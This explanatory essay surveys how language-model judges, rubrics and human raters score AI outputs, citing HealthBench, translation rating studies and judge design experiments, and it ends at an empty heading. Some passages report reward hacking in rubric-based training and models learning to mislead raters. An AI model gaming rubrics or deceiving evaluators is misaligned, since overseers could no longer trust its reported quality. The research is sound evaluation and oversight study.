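In 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced G-Eval, a judge that gets finer scores out of a five-point scale. Before a language model writes its verdict, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. G-Eval takes the probabilities $p(k)$ of the possible scores and calculates their average:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p(k)$$

Suppose the model assigns one answer a 10% probability of a score of 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. For a second answer, it assigns 30% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 10% to a 5, which averages 3.8. A judge that wrote only its most likely score would give both answers a 4.

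The average discards some information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both produce 4.0. Small differences between averages may also come from the model's bias toward certain numbers rather than from the text.

Some models don't give users access to these probabilities. GPT-4 didn't at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 scores per text and used the share of each score to estimate its probability. When a judge reasons at length before scoring, its reasoning may already have settled the score, which leaves little spread to average. Developers can instead sample the whole reply several times and average the results, much as DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from 32 critiques.

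### Adding up a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones. The judge decides for each criterion whether it holds for the answer, and a formula combines the decisions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version for training. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

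$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of each good feature it has and of each fault it avoids, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for a question about a child's fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that call for a doctor | 5 | Yes | 5 |
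| Explains how long such fevers usually last | 3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends an adult dose of medicine | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 9/12, or 0.75. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion, perhaps because the answer mentions that fevers pass, the reward rises to 12/12, or 1.0. If all the answers in a GRPO group deserve 0.75, one such mistake makes the overscored answer more likely and the others less likely, which would teach the policy to be vague about how long a fever lasts.

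How often a judge makes such mistakes depends heavily on the model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on rubrics for 1,000 medical prompts. The last column below adds a rough estimate of how often each judge would get all twelve criteria in a rubric right if its errors were independent.

| Judge | Agreement with the panel | Criteria wrongly credited | Criteria wrongly refused | All 12 right |
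|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Even the best judge here would make at least one error on most rubrics of that length. Errors on criteria with little weight do little harm, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors inflate the reward. The panel can also be wrong, since its members disagree with human graders on some criteria.

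### HealthBench

The best-known expert-written rubrics are those of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergency referrals and answering under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations, on which strong models are easier to tell apart.

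Most criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Weights run from −10 to 10. The paper used roughly 3,500 rubrics with a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

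The model grader, GPT-4.1, judges each criterion in a separate request, so one pass through the benchmark takes nearly 50,000 requests. A program then adds up the points for all criteria that hold, including negative points, and divides by the total positive points available. A model's overall score is the average over conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1 (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). The limits apply only to the average, so a single conversation can score below zero and pull it down.

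This is a different formula from the one for training, but the two are closely related. Let $S$ be the sum of points, $P$ the total of the positive weights and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. Then

$$\text{HealthBench score} = \frac{S}{P}, \qquad R = \frac{S+N}{P+N}$$

The fever answer has $S = 5$, $P = 8$ and $N = 4$, so it scores 0.625 by HealthBench's rule and 0.75 by the training formula. $P$ and $N$ are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so both formulas rank those answers identically. They also lead to the same GRPO updates, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The choice of formula matters when a developer averages over prompts or sets a pass mark. A blank reply to the fever question scores 0 by HealthBench's rule and 0.33 by the training formula, because it avoided the fault. A reply that only recommends the adult dose scores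 −0.5 and 0, respectively.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4.1 applies criteria as physicians do. Physicians judged whether model answers met any of 34 consensus criteria, which are general requirements that recur across conversations, taking one criterion at a time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Most cases had two judgments, and physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases.

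Since 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", OpenAI reported macro-F1, which weighs both verdicts equally and so doesn't reward a grader for always saying "met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses the same measure, gives this imbalance as the reason for preferring it to raw agreement. Let $a$ be the number of cases that grader and physician both call met, $b$ the number that both call not met, and $c$ the number on which they differ:

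$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+c} + \frac{2b}{2b+c}\right)$$

The grader that always says "met" gets 0.87 for the first fraction and 0 for the second, an average of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.709. Almost the same value, 0.708, would come from the following set of 100 verdicts, which is an illustration and not OpenAI's data:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 66 | 11 |
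| Physician: not met | 10 | 13 |

This grader's raw agreement is 79%, only two points higher than that of the grader that always outputs "met", but it finds 13 of the 23 failures and misses ten. Its macro-F1 of 0.709 is therefore much better than that of the always-"met" grader, but far from perfect.

When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the calculation on a random sample of 3,000 cases, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707, and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.681. This supports using the model where a single physician's verdict would have been acceptable. It doesn't show that the model is a better grader than a physician, because a grader with moderate opinions can agree with most physicians more often than two physicians with strong and different opinions agree with each other.

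A more serious limit is that the check covers only the 34 consensus criteria. About 85% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample were specific to one conversation, so the physicians' verdicts are no direct evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies them. Physicians sometimes disagree about criteria of this kind. When Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians apply case-specific criteria to model answers, the two agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Specific criteria may still be easier to apply than consensus ones, since finding a statement about antibiotics takes less judgment than deciding whether an answer suits its reader.

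### Rubrics that models write

Writing criteria by hand takes too long and costs too much for the number of prompts that training requires. RubricHub, a dataset from 2026, contains rubrics that language models wrote for about 110,000 prompts. Writing that many by hand would take about 32,000 hours and cost over $3.2 million, based on the time and cost per rubric that *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* reports for clinicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* took its rubrics from RubricHub, and the 12,519 medical prompts in the illustrative training run come from its training set.

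In these medical and science rubrics, every weight is positive, so the second sum in the reward formula is empty and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. A rubric can still penalize a fault indirectly, for example by giving points for not recommending the adult dose, but HealthBench's physicians wrote nearly a third of their criteria as explicit penalties. Without either kind of criterion, adding a false or useless paragraph doesn't lower an answer's score, and may raise it by meeting another criterion.

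Models seem to be good at adapting criteria that experts have written. Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench into Japanese so that advice about emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines would fit Japan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched the web and proposed a new wording for each criterion, and a specialist then accepted the proposal, kept the plain translation, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. The specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposals and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who had written each criterion. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the accepted proposals, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations.

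The comparison between model and specialist isn't quite fair to the specialists, who presumably rewrote the hardest criteria, and it covers only 45 criteria. More importantly, the model started from criteria and weights that physicians had chosen. Deciding what matters in a new case is a different task, and a reviewer checking a list of plausible criteria can easily overlook a missing one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) automates more of the process by generating its criteria from online medical consultations. It compared the model grader with physicians on 50 randomly selected cases, which tests whether the grader applies the criteria correctly but not whether they are the right criteria.

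### What changes with the prompt, the scale and the model

Researchers mostly choose a judge's design by intuition, and few test it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis that found that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. To measure how much design choices matter, they combined ten reasoning models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, making 120 judges. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for how positive they were and about 500 others for how toxic they were. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

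On average, a judge's mean score differed from the human mean by 0.11 points on the seven-point scale. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 points for positivity and 0.61 for toxicity, but they partly cancelled out. Most design choices had little effect on the positivity ratings. The toxicity ratings were more sensitive to these choices, and human raters also agreed less on toxicity. Detailed prompts with examples raised the agreement between judges and people from 0.91 to 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

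Judges that rated toxicity from −3 to 3 came out 0.31 points too high on average, while the other three scales had average deviations of 0.10 to 0.13. In a single design, changing only the scale could move the result by as much as 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale probably raised ratings because 0 suggests "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the lowest value, and a rating of 0 is equivalent to 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained the values reduced the error. Finer scales, from 0 to 1 with decimals or from 0 to 100, did slightly better than the coarse ones.

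Swapping only the model changed whether a judge rated too high or too low in 83% of comparisons. The best model depended on the prompt and rating scale. Across the combinations, five different models ranked first at least once on positivity, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3, an open-weights model, ranked first of ten in four toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third, so using a small panel makes more sense than searching for the single best judge.

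In a second experiment, the judges marked a model's answers to 600 very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 designs. Extra reasoning effort made no difference, probably because comparing an answer with a key takes little reasoning. Prompt detail did change the kind of error. Wrong answers marked as right made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors in 600, so these shares correspond to about 17 and 11 wrong acceptances. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ in leniency, and the more lenient one is worse for training because every wrong acceptance rewards a bad answer.

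The accuracy figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, their majority verdict became the correct label, so a mistake that almost all of them shared would count as correct. The researchers labeled the remaining 47 answers by hand, and judges that differed only in the model disagreed on those 36.5% of the time. The experiment also didn't test long free-form text. Design affected the verdicts more as the items became more subjective, which suggests that it would matter even more for essays.

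### What a reference text adds

Feng and colleagues did test judges on longer writing, by removing parts of the prompt. Their judge, GPT-5.2, scored model-written texts from four tasks: filling in a missing passage, revising a draft, expanding an outline and writing a whole piece from a short instruction. People with a background in writing had already rated nine model-written texts from 1 to 5 for each of 50 instructions per task. The researchers paired these texts and counted how often the judge's scores put a pair in the same order as the human ratings.

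| Judge prompt | Fill in a passage | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without descriptions of the score bands | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the list of qualities to assess | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference text did the most damage on every task. When the judge had only the short instruction and the finished piece, its agreement fell by 36 points to 56%, barely above the 50% of guessing. Averaged over the tasks, the reference was worth 25.5 points, the score descriptions 14.5 and the list of qualities 11. (Feng and colleagues call the score descriptions a rubric, but they aren't a checklist of weighted criteria like HealthBench's.)

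All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per task. If so, the 36-point gap is 18 pairs, too many to be luck, while the four-point gap on several tasks between removing the score descriptions and removing the list of qualities is only two pairs.

A reference matters less when the task is to fill a gap in a passage, probably because the surrounding text reveals a lot about what belongs there. A one-line instruction reveals much less about what the response should be. This may also be why MetricX-25, which always receives the source sentence, lost less than a point without reference translations, though its training on years of human ratings may have helped too.

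The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. On the task of filling in a passage, the human raters also saw the reference and were told to treat it as a 4 out of 5, so some of the agreement may come from the judge and the raters using the same reference. People who read an essay without a model answer may value other things.

The references also cost little, because Feng and colleagues started with professional texts and derived instructions that could have produced them. They replaced the human text with a model's in the 10.5% of cases where the model's text beat it. A developer who starts with users' requests must pay someone to write a reference, although the same reference, like a rubric, can be used to evaluate every answer to a prompt.

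### What a rubric makes visible and what it misses

The main argument for rubrics is that anyone can read them. A reward model outputs a score, such as 0.6, without reasons, and an LLM judge's critique may not give the real reasons for its score. With a rubric, a physician who has never seen the judge's code can find the criterion on which an answer lost points and dispute the criterion, its weight or the judge's verdict on it.

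Hisada and colleagues' work on HealthBench shows how useful it is to be able to read and correct the criteria. One criterion concerns the ingredients of a cough syrup. Replacing the drug's name with that of its Japanese counterpart would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product contains different ingredients. The team could see this problem in the text and correct it, but it would have been hard to detect from overall scores. When they graded 18 models with both the plain translation and the corrected version, the rankings were similar (Kendall correlation 0.82). Yet verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria the team had modified, compared with 7.3% when grading was simply repeated.

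Rubric scores can also be broken down by type of criterion. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results against HealthBench's criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. A single score would not have shown that omissions were their main weakness.

The objection is that a rubric can only score what its writers thought of. Agnoli and colleagues found that 22.2% of overviews contained a specific false or harmful claim, but they could calculate this only for questions whose rubric included such a claim. No specific criterion would deduct points for a dangerous mistake that no physician had foreseen. In the fever example, an answer could list the warning signs, explain how long fevers last, avoid the adult dose, then recommend an ice bath and still score 1.0.

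The problem gets worse when a model trains on the rubric, because it can improve on everything the rubric mentions and neglect the rest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a case where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original.

An obvious remedy is to add a general criterion, such as the requirement in HealthBench's consensus criteria that a response contain no factual errors. A criterion like that would cover the ice bath, but applying it requires knowing that ice baths are a bad idea for a feverish child, which isn't in the rubric. General criteria fill the gaps that specific, easily checked criteria leave, but they require the judge to answer the same broad question that the rubric was supposed to break up.

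## Studies of human raters: how reliable the standard is

People find broad criteria hard to apply too. A rater may not know enough to spot a factual error, or may stop reading before reaching it. Researchers who test an automated evaluator usually treat such ratings as correct. Several groups have checked the raters themselves by comparing them with better-qualified people or with each other.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

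Machine translation offers the most detailed comparison. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 WMT competition, which WMT's own raters had already scored. The ratings covered 1,418 segments (roughly, sentences) of English–German and 2,000 of Chinese–English, each in ten versions, most by machines and a few by human translators. Professional translators marked errors under MQM, the scheme that adds up minor and major errors. A separate pool of professionals and a pool of crowd workers, paid for small online tasks, scored each segment from 0 to 6. Each professional pool had six people per language pair, and three of the six rated each segment.

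These are some of the results for Chinese–English. A lower MQM score is better.

| Version | Rank by WMT's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | – | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human translator B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

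WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last, while both pools of professionals ranked the two human translations first by a clear margin. The method may explain part of this difference, because WMT's raters compared each version with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese original. But for the 0–6 scores, crowd workers and professionals did the same task, and the crowd workers still rated a machine highest and placed translator B seventh of ten.

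Crowd workers did much better on English–German. Their average scores put 41 of the 45 pairs of versions in the same order as the MQM ratings, compared with 27 for Chinese–English, where guessing would get about 22. Their main mistake in German was ranking a deliberately free human paraphrase fifth, while the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

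*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) suggests that crowd workers had seemed adequate for years because the studies supporting their use had tested older, weaker systems. Anyone can see that a garbled sentence is bad, but once the sentences are fluent, the remaining errors are mostly wrong meanings, and a rater needs to know both languages well to find them.

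Professionals disagree as well. On Chinese–English, each of the six MQM raters marked about 10,000 translated segments with the same mix of versions, yet the most lenient gave 3.50 error points on average and the strictest 6.27. The two professional pools ranked the ten versions almost identically, but their scores for individual segments had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5, which (ignoring ties) means they ordered about three-quarters of pairs the same way. Most of this disagreement averages out over many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of systems takes about 950 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English. Noise in individual ratings matters more in training, which needs a score for each answer.

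### What untrained raters notice

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, and the mach ​ine-written ones came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, OpenAI models from 2019 and 2020. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3, about the same as guessing. Agreement between workers on the GPT-3 set was close to zero after correcting for chance, although about half of their verdicts were "definitely human" or "definitely machine".

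Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because Clark and colleagues had already thrown out the work of nearly a fifth of their participants for giving vague, copied or irrelevant explanations. In a sample of the explanations they kept, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some readers took a feature such as a spelling error as a sign of a human writer, while others took the same feature as a sign of a machine. The researchers then tried three kinds of short training on another 1,170 people. The most effective kind, three practice texts with explained answers, raised accuracy to 55%.

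The study is only indirect evidence about ratings, because it tested whether readers could detect machine-written text, not whether they could judge its quality. A reader who can't tell that GPT-3 wrote a recipe may still notice that it gives no oven temperature. But readers who look mainly at spelling and tone will miss wrong facts in well-written text, and models write much better now than they did in 2021.

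In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group mark whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. To check that raters were paying attention, some texts paired a question with the answer to a different one. The raters scored these mismatched answers below the genuine ones over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgments on unrelated criteria.

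Hosking and colleagues then had models write the same kinds of texts under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the confident texts. By the researchers' own count, the hesitant texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and claimed less, yet crowd workers reported more errors in them. The researchers served as the experts and knew the hypothesis, so someone should repeat the comparison with independent fact-checkers. If the result holds, an evaluator can closely match crowd workers' ratings by learning to rate confident-sounding texts higher.

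Even carefully selected crowd workers can disagree. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) required crowd workers to pass a test before they looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for information that wasn't in the original text and 0.19 for information that the summary had distorted. Distortions are harder to find because a summary may contain all the right names and numbers but relate them incorrectly.

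### Two experts, one lesson

Experts can also disagree about a model's evaluation of a text. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models evaluate 12 well-regarded units of school science material against nine criteria, giving a score from 0 to 3 and a written rationale for each criterion. Two experts in science education independently marked whether they agreed with each of the 324 evaluations. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was about 0.29 in physical science, 0.47 in life science and 0.49 in earth science.

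These kappas apparently measure agreement about the models' evaluations, since the experts accepted or rejected what a model had written. They are therefore hard to compare with kappas from studies in which people score the material from scratch. Each expert accepted most scores, so if the kappas refer to the verdicts on scores, they correspond to raw agreement of about 71% in physical science and 77% in earth science.

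The two experts disagreed about what counts as learning science, as their ratings of one lesson show. In it, children of about eight build sculptures that balance on a point and work out what makes them stable. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the children to use ideas such as force, so it could turn into arts and crafts. Neither expert had overlooked anything, and more time with the lesson plan would probably not have led them to agree.

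### Raters who see the model's answer first

Human ratings may also be influenced by a model. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes an experiment in which crowd workers labelled subjective material with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's, but didn't make them faster. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

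Suppose a model agrees with independent raters on 70% of items. If raters who see its suggestion switch to it on a third of the other 30%, measured agreement rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed. The experts in He and colleagues' study also saw each model's score and reasons before judging them, which may partly explain why they accepted 86% of the rationales.

Readers of a published study often can't check for such problems. According to the Hindustan Times article, a review of 284 papers on long-form text generation found that more than half didn't report whether their human raters agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements.

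### Why raters disagree

Researchers usually settle disagreements among raters by majority vote. This works well against carelessness, because people who misread a sentence or click the wrong button mostly do so on different items, so the others outvote them. It doesn't work when most raters lack the same piece of knowledge, or when the question has more than one defensible answer. The following figures assume two possible verdicts and raters who decide independently, each with the stated chance of choosing a given verdict.

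| Situation | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters, right 80% of the time: majority is right | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Confident falsehood that only 40% of raters can spot: majority is right | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Open question on which 60% of people favour A: majority says A | 60% | 65% | 68% |

Each added pair of raters makes a wrong majority verdict on the confident falsehood more likely. Voting can help when uninformed raters guess independently and are right slightly more often than not. But the crowd workers in the translation study and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment erred in a consistent direction, towards literal translations or confident statements, and correcting that takes a rater who knows the subject.

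On the open question, a panel of three raters chooses A about two-thirds of the time and B otherwise, so the "correct" label depends on who happens to be on the panel. A panel of a hundred would almost always choose A. The label is then stable, but it shows only which view is more common. A panel of science educators would likewise settle the sculpture lesson by whichever view of science teaching had more supporters.

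Sometimes a question has more than one defensible answer only because it is badly written. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" lacks a clear definition. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, a chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because the citizen would apply too late. The agency can resolve this by deciding what the answer was supposed to achieve and writing that into the rubric, whereas a majority vote would leave that policy decision to contractors.

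### Forcing a single answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items on which a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict. Most rating tasks force people to pick one, and people and language models may choose differently in such cases. A person unsure whether a comment is offensive may tend to flag it, while a model acting as judge may tend to let it pass. The test counts this disagreement as the judge's error.

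This can select the wrong judge. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 comments have a clear verdict, and the other 40 could reasonably get either one.

| | Clear comments judged correctly | Open comments with the same verdict as people | Agreement under forced choice | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 100% |

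A developer who looks at forced-choice agreement picks judge A, the only one that makes real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable, and using these sets to evaluate judges. In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. On a task where few items have more than one reasonable verdict, the two methods should mostly choose the same judge. Response sets still depend on careful raters, because a lazy rater can accept every option, which makes any judge look right.

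### The highest agreement an evaluator can reach

Noise in the ratings also limits how well even a perfect evaluator can do. Take a choice between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Suppose each rater is right with probability $p$ and raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

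for raters who do better than chance. If raters agree 80% of the time, then $p = (1+\sqrt{0.6})/2$, or about 0.89. An evaluator that is always right would match one of these raters on only 89% of items, because the rater is wrong on the rest.

| Two raters agree on | Each rater is right on | A perfect evaluator matches one rater on |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% | 89% |
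| 90% | 95% | 95% |

When raters agree with each other 80% of the time, an evaluator as accurate as one rater also matches another rater on 80% of items, and a perfect evaluator would match on only 89%. A study with a hundred items could easily miss a nine-point difference. The developer can widen the range by comparing the evaluator with the majority vote of three raters, which would be right about 96% of the time under the same assumptions.

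The formula assumes that raters err independently. Suppose instead that a confident falsehood fools every rater on 20% of items, and that on the other 80% they err independently and are each right about 85% of the time. Two raters still agree on 80% of items overall, but each is right on only 68%, compared with the 89% that the formula gives.

An evaluator that is always right would match a single rater on 68% of items, while one that is right on the ordinary items but wrong about the same falsehoods as the raters would match on 88%. By the usual standard, the second would look better than a human rater and the first clearly worse, even though the second is wrong on a fifth of all items. A majority vote wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every rater makes the same mistake. Only another source of information, such as a specialist or a later test, can show which evaluator to trust.

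### Tasks on which people are wrong together

Bowkis and colleagues argue that some important tasks, which they call hard to supervise, are like this throughout. Their main concern is AI agents that do research on the safety of other AI systems. Such research must ultimately estimate how likely the next system is to pursue a hidden objective. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much those prove.

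They argue that if people systematically misjudge some kinds of research, agents trained on their judgements will make mistakes in that research, and human reviewers will tend to miss those mistakes. They add that training for approval makes this worse because it removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In some experiments, models have learned to mislead their raters in this way. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

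They cite the history of science as evidence that human judgement of research can fail systematically. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example is slightly unfair to the physicists, who knew of no other wave that travelled without a medium. Even so, an evaluator trained on physicists' verdicts in 1880 could have matched them almost perfectly on the aether, and the physicists' agreement with each other would not have revealed the error.

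A few famous mistakes don't show how common such tasks are, though, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this. The studies of raters show the same problem on a smaller scale, where the errors are visible. For Chinese–English translation, an evaluator that reproduced the WMT crowd workers' ranking would have put a human translation last. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics agreed with professional translators better than those crowd workers did, so a metric could be penalised for disagreeing with the crowd workers even when it was closer to the professionals. Researchers could discover this because they had professionals to compare against, but there may be no better-qualified group to ask on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

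An evaluator's agreement with human raters can still be useful over a whole task, because raters can make systematic errors and still be right more often than not. In the example with the confident falsehoods, copying a rater gives the right verdict 68% of the time, which is better than guessing. But on items where raters share a mistake, agreement is evidence that the evaluator makes it too. The agreement figure doesn't show which verdicts are right, and a model trained to maximise approval is rewarded for answers that raters wrongly approve.

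### Better raters and smaller questions

Professional translators who could see the whole document made distinctions that crowd workers missed. Under MQM, raters also mark the words that contain an error, which Freitag and colleagues think helps to prevent them from penalising a good translation for not being literal. This takes raters longer, and it's hard to tell how much of the improvement in ratings came from MQM, since professionals using a simple 0–6 scale ranked the systems almost the same way. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters to keep a general impression of a text from affecting scores on specific criteria, but they expect some ambiguity to remain.

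Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest choosing and training judges carefully, making agents point out the important decisions in their work, and using structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But they expect these measures to fall short, because human judgement has limits that training and time don't remove. The rater studies neither confirm nor refute this, since Clark and colleagues' training took only minutes and its failure is little evidence of what a month of training could do.

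Another approach is to split a hard task into parts that people can judge. A person who can't assess a whole research project might still be able to check one calculation or one disputed step. In debate, one such proposal, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a single point that a human can decide. Bowkis and colleagues consider this more promising but raise two doubts about it.

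When a task is split into parts, some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, experts have to use judgement to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and they may disagree or all be wrong. Current proposals assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. Splitting the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

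The other doubt is about how to combine the verdicts. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If those chances were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they would all be wrong one time in five. People could judge every paper correctly, including its uncertainty, and still end up far too confident that the system is safe. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing ways of splitting tasks don't handle this well because they were designed for arguments whose parts combine by simple logic.

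They propose testing the remedies on tasks that experts find easy and other people find hard. The experts' verdicts would serve as the answer key, and researchers could measure how much closer non-experts get to it with better interfaces, deliberation or smaller questions. Researchers could also use finished research projects whose results the AI agents haven't seen. Success would show that a method helps people judge work beyond their own expertise, but anyone using it on questions that no expert can answer yet would still need some trust that it works there too.

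## Studies that compare evaluators with human ratings

Human ratings remain the usual standard for testing an evaluator, despite these faults. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made LLM judges popular. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. They asked GPT-4 the same question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of pairs, and two human raters agreed with each other on 81%.

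Many of the pairs were easy to judge because the six chatbots ranged widely in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained for conversation. GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly every pair when the two chatbots were far apart in quality, and on about 70% when they were close. Agreement also depended heavily on how ties were treated. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of pairs and people agreed with each other on 63%.

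### What the gap between raw agreement and kappa contains

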